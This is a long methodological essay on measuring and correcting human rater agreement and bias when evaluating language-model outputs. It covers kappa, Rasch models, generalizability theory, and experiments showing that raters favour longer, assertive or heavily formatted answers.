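Random placement on the screen also guards against a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. If the new model were always on the left, that habit would count as a preference for the new model. It can also inflate agreement, since two raters who always pick the left-hand answer will agree on every pair if they see the same order. If the software shuffles the order separately for each rater, they will agree on about half the pairs and kappa will be about zero, as it should be when choices don't depend on what the answers say.

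### Perfect agreement on the wrong answers

Shuffling cannot remove a preference for longer answers, because the longer answer is longer on either side of the screen. Suppose two raters always choose the longer answer, and length has nothing to do with quality. They agree on every pair. With random labels, each picks A about half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and

κ = (1 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 1

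But the longer answer is the better one in only half the pairs, so their accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

Two conscientious raters who each find the better answer 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.16. Their agreement is far lower than that of the pair who measure length, but their verdicts are much more useful. The majority verdict of five such raters would be right about 84% of the time, while that of five raters who all prefer length would still be right half the time.

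Nakamura and colleagues describe the same tension in classifying texts. Anyone can replicate a mechanical rule, such as counting how often a keyword appears, but the count may miss the concept the researcher wants to measure.

### Whether raters repeat their own verdicts

A rater can also disagree with themselves. To measure intra-rater reliability, a researcher has the rater judge some pairs again after a gap, preferably in the opposite order, and computes the same coefficients as if the two sessions came from two raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that this is standard practice in essay grading and clinical diagnosis but completely absent from human ratings in existing language benchmarks.

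Low agreement between raters is hard to interpret without knowing how often each rater repeats their own verdicts when grading the same pairs again. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs. If each also repeats only 70% of their own verdicts, inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement. If each repeats 95%, they almost certainly apply different standards, and clearer guidelines or a discussion might help. A longer gap before the second grading and a larger number of pairs make it harder for raters to answer from memory.

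Haldar and Hockenmaier ran this test on model judges, which retain nothing from earlier runs. They had three models compare the same conversations on three separate occasions. The most consistent, Qwen 3, had an alpha of 0.563 across its three runs and gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases.

Turning off the randomness in a model judge's output can make it more consistent, but it didn't make the judges more accurate. The judges were tested on spotting factual errors in summaries and scored by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correct and faulty summaries. Qwen 3 scored 79.2% with randomness turned off, 79.4% on an average random run, and 80.6% with the majority vote of three random runs. The same order held for the other two models.

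### How certain is a coefficient?

A coefficient from 100 pairs is only an estimate. A rough standard error for kappa is

√[p_o(1 − p_o) / N] / (1 − p_e)

In the example with evenly split verdicts, this gives a standard error of 0.06 and a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.92. With 90 votes for A, the standard error is 0.17 and the interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77. Lopsided verdicts make kappa less certain as well as lower. Nakamura and colleagues point out that with 100 texts and a rare category, changing a single label can shift alpha a lot.

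A bootstrap is more flexible than a formula. The researcher draws items at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates the coefficient. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports such intervals for both AC1 and Fleiss' kappa. The researcher should draw whole items, with all their ratings, because three verdicts on the same pair all depend on how close the two answers are and so are not independent.

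Verdicts from the same person are related too, and studies with few raters can badly overstate their precision by ignoring this. Suppose five raters each judge 200 pairs and prefer the new model in 55% of the 1,000 verdicts, and the new model's win rate varies between raters with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A 95% interval that treats the verdicts as independent runs from 52% to 58%, which favors the new model. An interval that accounts for the differences between raters is much wider. The standard error of the five raters' average is 8/√5, or about 3.6 points, and with only five people the 95% interval extends about 10 points either side, from 45% to 65%. Other raters might well prefer the old model.

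A bootstrap can allow for this by resampling raters as well as items, but five raters are too few for it to work well. A study that small can either recruit more raters or limit its claim to the ones it has. Mohsin's study had five raters too, and a gap of 0.07 points between first and second place.

### The disputed cut-offs

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. Many researchers apply these thresholds to kappa too. Haldar and Hockenmaier call 0.8 the commonly accepted threshold of good agreement. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe their alpha of 0.585 as "commonly regarded as decent agreement".

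A fixed cut-off stops researchers from deciding that whatever value they got is good enough. But the prevalence example shows that values can be hard to compare across studies. Two raters who agree on 90% of pairs can have a kappa of 0.80 or one far below 0.67, depending on how often A wins, and a researcher can get a low value above the cut-off by switching from kappa to AC1. It would be more honest to choose the coefficient before seeing the data, or to report several.

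The level of agreement a study needs also depends on how its verdicts will be used. A clinic that acts on one rater's opinion of one reply needs high agreement. A developer who averages thousands of verdicts to compare two models can manage with less, if the raters' errors are unrelated to which model wrote the reply.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that the experts who rated summaries for the SummEval benchmark had a kappa of 0.413 in their first round and 0.713 in their second. Someone who saw only the second figure would think the task had passed the 0.67 test. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports agreement from before its raters resolved their differences, which better predicts how well new raters would agree.

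### Is disagreement noise or information?

Researchers usually handle disagreement by averaging the scores or taking a majority vote. This makes sense if there is a right answer and raters miss it at random, because their errors tend to cancel out. Some researchers argue that disagreement contains real information about the text or the raters, and that a majority vote discards that information.

Nakamura and colleagues have good evidence that much of the disagreement between raters isn't random. The three authors independently classified 100 texts from each of the 14 studies, and 13 language models classified the same texts. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models matched one of the authors on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed with each other, and on about 66% when they didn't. Random slips by two people would not predict whether a model agrees with a third,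 so some texts must be harder to classify than others.

Better instructions resolved some of the disagreement. In one study, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then reclassified the same texts. Their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. This probably overstates what new raters would gain, since the researchers had written the rules themselves and had seen the texts before. But agreement also rose for most of the recent models, which had no such advantage.

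Some disagreement would remain even with perfect instructions, because people want different things. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research in which raters' demographic backgrounds influenced what they found offensive, and their social and political attitudes affected what they labelled sexist. Suppose six out of ten users prefer a formal reply and four prefer a casual one. A majority vote will pick the formal reply in every such pair, and a model trained on those labels will write formally for everyone. Adding more raters wouldn't fix this, because the disagreement doesn't come from rater error.

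Repeated judgments can help distinguish noise from a real difference in preference. If people drift in and out of the minority when they judge the pairs again, the disagreement is mostly noise. If the same four people choose the casual reply each time, it is a preference, and the study should report the 60–40 split. The two clinicians who gave 4s and 2s to the same mental health answers seem closer to this second case, because they applied different standards. On questions of fact, however, a stable disagreement still means that someone is wrong, as when one rater consistently overlooks an invented statistic.

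When nobody can settle the contested items, a researcher can still show how much they affect the result. Nakamura and colleagues propose computing the result twice, counting all the contested items for one side and then for the other. Suppose a new model clearly wins 55 of 100 pairs, clearly loses 30, and careful raters could reasonably choose either side in the other 15. Its win rate is then between 55% and 70%, so it comes out ahead under either assumption. With 45 clear wins and 40 contested pairs, the range would be 45% to 85%, and the new model might not be ahead.

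### What published studies leave out

Readers can make these distinctions only if papers describe how the rating worked. Kunilovskaya and colleagues surveyed 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at major language-technology conferences and in one journal. The papers contained 2,667 rating tasks. The team used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details from each paper.

Papers reported where the raters came from for 90.4% of tasks, how expert they were for 86.5%, and how many items they rated for 86.0%. The papers provided usable guidelines for only 34.1% of tasks, reported the raters' language proficiency for only 24.0%, and mentioned training for only 18.7%. They also often left out pay, demographics, agreement values and how the researchers settled disagreements.

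Throughout the period, studies that used raters to evaluate models reported less than studies that built datasets. This is unfortunate, because those ratings are often the only evidence for the claim that one model beats another. A reporting checklist the field adopted in 2022 doesn't seem to have helped much, because reporting was already improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards.

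These percentages are approximate. The authors tested the model on 41 papers that people had also coded, and it agreed with the final human labels about as well as the people had agreed with one another. But on whether a paper had released usable guidelines, the human coders' alpha was 0.328, so the 34.1% is less precise than it looks. The authors also chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human raters, and they warn that reporting may be worse in other papers. Some teams may also have taken steps they didn't report, such as training their raters.

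Even so, there has probably been progress on agreement itself. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a 2021 review in which only 18% of 135 papers analyzed agreement at all.

Leaving out what the raters scored can change how a result looks. Mohsin's paper describes five raters scoring all 1,050 answers, so each rater's average for a model should cover 210 answers. But 122 of the 125 individual rater averages in the paper match a whole number divided by 21, the number of filings. This would be extremely unlikely if each average covered 210 scores. The raters may instead have given each model one score per filing, which would leave a tenth as much data as the description implies.

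Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that every paper report how it recruited raters, how many there were, how many items they judged and how many people judged each item. Their list also includes training, language proficiency, expertise, pay, quality control and access to the guidelines. For a pairwise study, readers also need to know about placement, repeated verdicts and any check on accuracy. A full account fits in two paragraphs. All the numbers in this example are invented:

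> The study recruited 30 fluent English speakers without specialist knowledge through an online panel and paid them $20 an hour. They read the guidelines in Appendix A, practised on 12 pairs with feedback, and then compared a new and an old model's answers to 300 factual questions. Each person judged 30 pairs, and three people judged each pair independently. They chose the more accurate answer and could not declare a tie. The software shuffled the answer order separately for each rater, and the data file labels the answers A and B at random. The results exclude verdicts from two more people who failed a test on hidden check items, under a rule written before the study began. Raters preferred the new model in 62% of 900 verdicts (95% interval 55% to 69%, from a bootstrap over both pairs and raters). They were unanimous on 180 pairs and split on 120, which gives 73.3% agreement between pairs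 of raters and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 (0.37 to 0.57). Alpha is 0.43 if the answers are labelled by model instead. At least a week later, each rater judged 10 of their pairs again in the opposite order, and they repeated 252 of 300 verdicts (84%). Two specialists checked 60 pairs against reference works without seeing the ratings. The majority of raters had chosen the more accurate answer in 47 of these pairs, and the longer answer in 9 of the 13 they got wrong. The published data include every verdict, with a code for each rater.

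## Correcting for severe and lenient raters

Two raters can rank answers in the same order while one scores every answer two points lower, as in the earlier example. If those raters scored different answers, the ones scored by the harsher rater would look two points worse than equally good answers scored by the other. Testing companies have long dealt with this problem when marking essays. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the testing field's statistical methods to human scores of AI output.

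They concentrate on two rater habits, severity or leniency and centrality. A severe rater tends to give lower scores than other raters whatever the quality of the output, and a lenient rater tends to give higher ones. Centrality is overusing the middle of the scale, such as giving only 3s, 4s and 5s on a scale from 1 to 7, which makes good and bad outputs look more alike than they are.

Large testing companies employ many experienced raters, and some research has found few large differences in severity among them. AI developers often hire smaller groups for temporary projects, so one or two unusually severe or lenient raters can shift the results.

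### The many-facet Rasch model

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of an output from the strictness of the person who scored it. In its simplest form,

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − ρ − τ_k

P_k and P_(k−1) are the probabilities that the rater gives scores k and k − 1. θ is the quality of the output, ρ is the severity of the rater, and τ_k is a threshold for how hard it is to move up from k − 1 to k. All three are in the same units, so one more unit of severity has the same effect as one less unit of quality. The paper's version also subtracts a term for each quality dimension, because high marks may be easier to get for accuracy than for coverage. It also gives each rater their own thresholds.

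Suppose two raters score summaries from 1 to 3, with thresholds at −1 and 1. The strict rater has a severity of 1 and the lenient rater has a severity of −1. Summary A has a quality of 1 and summary B has a quality of 0. If A goes to the strict rater, θ − ρ is 0, and the formula gives probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21% for the three scores, an average of 2.0. If B goes to the lenient rater, θ − ρ is 1, and the probabilities are 6%, 47% and 47%, an average of 2.4, so B scores higher on average even though A is better.

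| Expected score from | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Lenient rater | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Rater of average severity | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Once a researcher has estimated how severe the two raters are, they can compare the corrected scores in the bottom row, where A moves ahead of B. Language testers call these scores fair averages, and *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses them as the reference scores for learners' essays. A single real score is a whole number and much noisier than these averages, so the correction is reliable only with many scores.

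The thresholds capture centrality. If the thresholds are −3 and 3 instead, a rater of average severity gives A the middle score 87% of the time, and the expected scores for A and B are 2.1 and 2.0. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, with larger values meaning heavier use of the middle. (One sentence in their paper associates central raters with closely spaced thresholds, which contradicts both their index and this arithmetic.)

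### What the correction changed

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the method on scores that OpenAI had collected for an earlier project on summarization. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The data contain 6,312 ratings for 639 articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models trained in different ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

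Agreement between raters was modest. On 371 summaries that at least two people had scored, a kappa that gives credit for near misses ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Many raters gave mostly 7s for accuracy and coherence, which may mean that the summaries were good or that the raters couldn't tell them apart.

Most raters had severity estimates near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also used the middle of the scale unusually often.

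The correction changed which system ranked first. By raw averages, the best language model was T5, followed by one trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the others and above the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored the new top-ranked model. They conclude that developers who rely on raw averages may choose the wrong system.

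That risk is real, but there is reason to doubt that rater severity caused this reversal. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A strict rater who does this lowers every system's average by a similar amount, so severity alone shouldn't change the ranking much. But the 6,312 ratings average only about ten per article, so some sets were incomplete, and severity could have mattered there.

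The researchers also fitted the Rasch model to each system separately, after failing to get a version that included the systems as a facet to work. Each fit has its own zero point, and they don't describe a step to align the 19 scales, so some of the reordering may come from the scales rather than the raters. A simpler model with no rater terms had also already moved one of the human-feedback models from third place to second, so part of the reordering appeared before any correction for raters. Without an independent measure of the summaries' quality, we can't tell which ranking is more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, which seems fair.

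The finding about Rater 10 is more convincing, because it recurs across many systems. A project manager can use estimates of severity and centrality to decide whom to retrain and on what, whereas a low kappa shows only that raters disagree. The paper suggests flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure, although in a group of 15 that is less than one person. Raters' severity also varied from system to system. Some of this variation is probably noise from small samples, but if the rest is real, a single severity figure for each rater is too simple.

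Raters can differ in more than severity. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a similar model to 1,600 summaries from SummEval, which three experts and five crowdworkers had scored. Corrected scores from all eight people correlated at 0.41 with corrected scores from language models, while those from the experts alone correlated at 0.69. Since the fitted model had already adjusted for severity in both cases, the crowdworkers probably differed from the experts in some other way, such as making more random errors or having a different idea of a good summary.

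### Why raters have to overlap

Estimating a rater's severity requires knowing which scores that rater gave and having raters score some of the same outputs. Cong and colleagues found very few public summarization data sets that identify their raters and suit this kind of analysis.

Suppose one group of raters scores only system X, another group scores only system Y, and X gets lower scores. X may be worse, or its raters may be harsher. If we add 1 to the quality of every output from X and 1 to the severity of every rater in the first group, θ − ρ stays the same for every score. The two explanations fit the data equally well, and collecting more scores the same way wouldn't distinguish them.

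Software may still produce estimates in this situation. The *Subset connectedness* section of the guide to Winsteps, a program for fitting these models, warns that the output is ambiguous and perhaps misleading, although comparisons within each group remain sound.

The overlap can be indirect. If raters 1 and 2 share some outputs and raters 2 and 3 share others, a researcher can compare 1 with 3 through 2. *Judging Plans and Facets* requires only enough links to put every rater and every output in one frame of reference, but weak links give less precise estimates. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, found the smallest errors when two raters scored every examinee. If most examinees can be scored only once, they recommend that all the raters also score one common set. Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness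 in Rater Response Model Estimation*, call such a set a linkage set.

A large project can use the same idea. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hate speech. The original measurement scale is based on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 ratings.

A good plan can fail if raters don't follow it. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes raters who are supposed to change partners but keep working with the same ones, which splits the data into unconnected groups. It advises project staff to start the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, while they can still fix the problem. Once rating has ended, they have to add an assumption, such as that the groups are equally severe on average. That assumption is easier to defend if the project assigned raters at random.

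### More raters or more prompts?

A project also has to decide how many scores to collect and how to spread them. Generalizability theory divides the variance in scores into shares for the systems, the prompts, the raters and their combinations. If every rater scores every system on every prompt, the reliability of the systems' average scores, following Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, is

G = V_s / [V_s + V_sp/n_p + V_sr/n_r + V_e/(n_p × n_r)]

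V_s is the variance between systems, which the study is meant to measure. V_sp is the variance from systems doing better on some prompts than others, V_sr is the variance from raters favoring particular systems, and V_e is the remaining variance. The study uses n_p prompts and n_r raters.

Suppose these four shares are 10%, 40%, 5% and 45%, in that order. G then depends on the size of the study:

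| | 1 rater | 4 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 80 prompts | 0.62 | 0.84 |

If a study has one rater and 20 prompts, quadrupling either number means collecting 80 scores for each system. Adding raters helps more here, because more prompts can't average out one person's liking for a particular system. G can't exceed 0.67 with one rater, however many prompts there are, or 0.83 with 20 prompts, however many raters there are. If the systems' results depended more on the prompt and less on the rater, adding prompts would help more.

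Severity doesn't appear in the formula because a strict rater who scores every system lowers all of their scores equally. Severity matters when different raters score different systems, or when a system has to reach a fixed score. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), human raters of student essays varied more in severity than AI raters did, but the human scores had the higher coefficient, 0.81 compared with 0.71 for the AI scores, with two tasks and two raters. With one human rater, the test needed at least four prompts of each type to reach the target reliability.

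### What cancels in a paired comparison

Choosing between two outputs removes severity without any statistical correction. *Rank ordering and paired comparisons* (Bramley and Oates, 2010) gives the example of a severe judge who thinks two pieces of work both deserve a B and a lenient judge who thinks both deserve an A. The judges can still agree on which piece is better.

Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, sets out the algebra, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Andrich. A judge's impression of a piece of work is its quality S, minus the judge's severity F, plus a random error e. The judge picks A if the difference between the two impressions is positive:

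(S_A − F + e_A) − (S_B − F + e_B) = S_A − S_B + e_A − e_B

F has disappeared, but only because it was the same for both pieces. A preference for longer answers, or for whichever answer comes first, affects one answer more than the other. If A comes first, these preferences can be added to the model:

log-odds of choosing A = θ_A − θ_B + b(L_A − L_B) + c

L is the length of an answer, b is how much the rater favors length, and c is how much the rater favors the first position. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5, answer B is longer by one unit, and position has no effect. A rater who ignores length (b = 0) picks A 62% of the time, while a rater with b = 1 picks A only 38% of the time.

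Allowing ties brings back a personal standard, since raters differ in how close two outputs must be before they call them equal. The British exam studies that Bramley reviews didn't allow ties, and in some, judges were told to toss a coin if they couldn't decide. GDPval's graders could declare ties, so part of their disagreement may have come from differences in how readily they did so.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) measured position bias separately for each rater. Annotators compared 15 pairs of outputs for an instruction and then the same pairs in reverse order, and the researchers calculated the share of pairs on which each annotator showed the bias. They also counted how often people preferred the longer output, though that count alone doesn't show a bias.

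*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) provides better evidence that length can mislead. In its comparisons of answers to clinical questions, the preferred answers were systematically longer than the others and tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria, though the extra length may have made them more useful in other ways.

A statistical model can also include terms for each rater's habits. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a set of mental healthcare questions annotated by clinicians, estimates an offset and a slope for each annotator. It limits the size of both so that the correction removes some noise but keeps most of the differences in the clinicians' preferences.

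### Biases that all raters share

Researchers can look for unusual judges by comparing each verdict with what the fitted scale predicts. As Bramley explains, a judge who often prefers low-ranked work probably has a different idea of quality from the others. Because this check compares judges with the group, it can't detect a mistake that the whole group makes.

If every rater has the same preference for length, b, their verdicts depend on θ + bL for each answer, and the analysis treats that sum as quality. No rater looks unusual, and the generalizability coefficient may even rise, because systems that write long answers beat systems that write short ones more consistently. The two raters in the earlier example who always chose the longer answer would pass all of these checks.

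A shared position bias is easier to find than a shared preference for length because, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, a judge with a position bias will contradict their own verdicts when the order changes. Reversing the order doesn't expose a length preference, so researchers need other evidence, such as an answer key, a rewritten version with the same content, or a regression on style features like the one Chatbot Arena uses.

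Shared severity is just as hard to detect. If the scale's zero is the average rater and all the raters are too harsh, the average is too harsh as well. The correction would also treat the strictest of the three mental health experts as severe even if only that expert applied the proper standard.

Sachdeva and Boudol found a difference of this kind between people and nine language models that rated hate speech. A scale built only from the language models' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of 0.92. But the language models needed much stronger content than people did before they agreed that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Their ratings for violence agreed fairly well with one another (alpha = 0.758), so the researchers could see the difference only by comparing the two scales. Even that comparison can't detect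 a bias that people and language models share.

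## Experiments with planted errors and altered tone

Researchers can look for biases that raters share by planting known faults in the answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers with deliberate mistakes, then looked at how much each kind of mistake lowered an answer's rating.

### Answers with deliberate mistakes

Wu and Aji used 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and left out maths, coding and creative writing. GPT-4 answered each question in six ways. One answer was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had several minor errors, and one had several major errors. The last two were meant to be factually correct but read as if written by a learner of English, either an advanced learner who misspelled words or an intermediate one who made grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each version at about 100 words and again at about 50,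 making 12 answers per question. Wu and Aji then read all the answers and edited any that didn't contain the intended mistakes.

Some errors were much easier to spot than others. The answer about stress with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The one with minor errors suggested meditating with a professional called John Zen. GPT-4 had invented him, but a reader has little reason to doubt that he exists.

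Judges saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or declared a tie. Showing every pair in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. All of them were judged by 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each worker had completed over 5,000 earlier tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. Another 20 people, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the comparisons. Wu and Aji call this group experts, though their expertise was in English, not the subjects of the questions. GPT-4 and Claude-1, two models from 2023, also acted as judges.

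Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each type of answer starts at 1,000, and after every comparison its rating changes by

32 × (actual score − expected score)

The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected score depends on the gap between the two ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

### What each mistake cost

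| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
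| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Cutting a correct answer to 50 words lowered its rating among crowd workers by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by only 66. These ratings imply that a 100-word answer with major errors would score about 58% against a correct 50-word answer, counting ties as half a win. Crowd workers also rated the answer with major errors slightly higher than the ungrammatical one.

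The experts had different priorities. Major errors lowered an answer's score by 270 points, shortness by 133 and bad grammar by 54. Wu and Aji write in their abstract that answers with factual errors scored higher than short or ungrammatical ones, but the experts scored them higher only when they had a single minor error. Bad grammar lowered the scores the two models gave more than major factual errors did.

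Each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so small rating gaps between types mean little. The 270-point gap is less likely to be due to chance. The true gap may be even larger, because ratings that all start at 1,000 need many comparisons to move apart.

Wu and Aji conclude that the crowd workers didn't check facts properly. Some may not have read carefully either, since the main safeguard during the task was a 20-second wait before they could submit a verdict. But random voting pulls all the ratings towards 1,000, which could explain why major errors lowered ratings so little, but not why length affected ratings more than those errors.

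The experiment shows how judges weighed facts against length and grammar, but it still isn't a clean test of style bias. The judging criteria included level of detail, so a longer correct answer may deserve to win. GPT-4 also wrote each answer from scratch, so the content could differ in other ways. For the question about stress, the correct answer recommended exercise, diet and sleep, while the misspelled one began with deep breathing.

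### Separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language

As a remedy, Wu and Aji asked judges to compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and quality of language, and calculated an Elo rating for each criterion.

This helped GPT-4. In its overall verdicts, it had rated 100-word answers with several minor errors above correct 50-word ones, 1206 to 1096. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the correct short answers higher, 1158 to 993. The answers with major errors also fell below the ungrammatical ones, as they should on accuracy.

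The crowd workers barely improved. Among the 50-word answers, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 963 and that of answers with several major errors at 955. In the final version of the paper, published in January 2025, Wu and Aji still reported no significant improvement in the crowd's evaluations and called for further investigation.

A likely reason is that GPT-4 had already noticed many of the errors. Its written explanations show that it sometimes detected the errors in a long answer and still preferred that answer to a correct short one. When the question was about accuracy alone, those errors lowered the answer's rating. A more specific question could not help crowd workers who had never noticed the errors.

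The format may also have affected the results, since GPT-4 judged each quality in a separate prompt, whereas people answered all three questions on one screen. With separate prompts, GPT-4 scored correct short answers higher on accuracy than 100-word answers with one minor error, 1158 to 1120. When Wu and Aji used a single prompt instead, it went back to scoring the flawed answers higher, 1221 to 1146. Crowd workers might also do better if each person judged only one quality, but Wu and Aji didn't test that.

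Even GPT-4 didn't fully separate the qualities when it judged each one with its own prompt. It rated the language of 100-word answers at 1415 when the facts were correct and 995 when there were several major errors, although GPT-4 had not been told to make the language worse when it wrote the answers.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

People also let one quality affect their judgment of another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included attention checks in which one output answered a different request. Crowd workers rated these outputs lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. They also marked more factual errors in these outputs, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of an output and then expect a bad one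 to contain mistakes.

For their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked five language models to summarize news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. They produced four sets of outputs by adding a hidden instruction to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words as if for a child, or to use long words and technical terms. A fifth set had no such instruction.

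One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the outputs were. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the outputs really contained, so the authors checked 300 outputs themselves.

The table gives the percentage of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals to answer.

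| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, but Hosking and colleagues found about twice as many errors there as in the cautious ones. The gap between the two groups was 22.3 percentage points for authoritative outputs and 5.4 for cautious ones. They conclude that raters trust assertive text more and are less likely to notice its mistakes.

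The authors' percentages fit about 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, which is too few to be sure that the authoritative outputs really had more errors. The difference between the two gaps is better evidence, but still imprecise. The authors also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The crowd's percentages probably understate what individual raters noticed, because each output received the most common verdict from several people, so an error that only one of them caught would usually disappear.

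A larger problem is that the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. The cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused 24% of requests under the cautious instruction, compared with 3.5% without one. Hosking and colleagues excluded the refusals, but the remaining cautious and authoritative outputs still contained different claims. Some errors may have been easier to spot than others.

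Complex language had no such effect. The authors had expected long words to make a text sound more expert and therefore more accurate, but crowd workers marked errors at about the same rate in simple and complex outputs. The gap between the crowd workers and the authors was smaller for the complex outputs.

Raters also gave more assertive outputs higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that an assertive tone raises scores, or that good answers sound assertive because they contain definite claims. Where tone is the cause, RLHF will train models to sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models also differed in other ways.

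### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for formatting preferences in existing votes instead of changing the answers. They used 49,865 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question and vote on answers from two unnamed models.

| Share of answers containing | Preferred answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
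| Lists | 38.84% | 31.67% |
| Bold text | 7.61% | 4.54% |
| Links | 1.20% | 1.08% |
| Emojis | 0.73% | 0.62% |

Winning answers were more likely to contain lists and bold text. They were also longer, averaging 192 words compared with 160. The paper's abstract includes links and emojis among the formats that evaluators favor, but according to its results section, humans do not share GPT-4's preference for them. The differences in the human judgments are small and slightly favor both, but too few answers contain either to show whether humans have a weak preference.

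Models that use more lists and bold text may also give better answers, and some questions call for a list, so none of these figures shows that formatting itself wins votes.

Zhang and colleagues also made pairs that were identical except for one format, which comes much closer to isolating style. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87.25%, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. The result for links may partly reflect content, because removing a link can also remove a source. Only models judged these pairs, so the results don't show how much formatting sways people. *Style Outweighs Substance* later reported that model judges' preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following.

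Length preferences in human data also vary in size. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. But even a slight preference can matter, because RLHF can greatly amplify it (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). The same paper warns that penalizing length everywhere can remove useful information, since people have good reason to want longer answers to some requests.

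### Rewriting the same content

To isolate style, a researcher can rewrite a text in another style and have raters compare the two versions. If the claims and evidence are the same, a consistent preference must come from the wording. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of scientific papers, explains that comparing existing papers can't separate the effects of style and research quality, because papers with different writing styles normally differ in quality too.

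It is hard to change a text's tone without changing its content. In one of that paper's sample rewrites, a method that changes a text's style "while preserving" its content becomes one that does so "while seeking to preserve" it, which is a weaker claim. Someone therefore has to compare the versions before the raters see them. For *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of how models judge research ideas, people checked 320 pairs to see whether the rewrites had kept the scientific content. It also helps if both versions are rewrites, because the model doing the rewriting may add patterns of its own.

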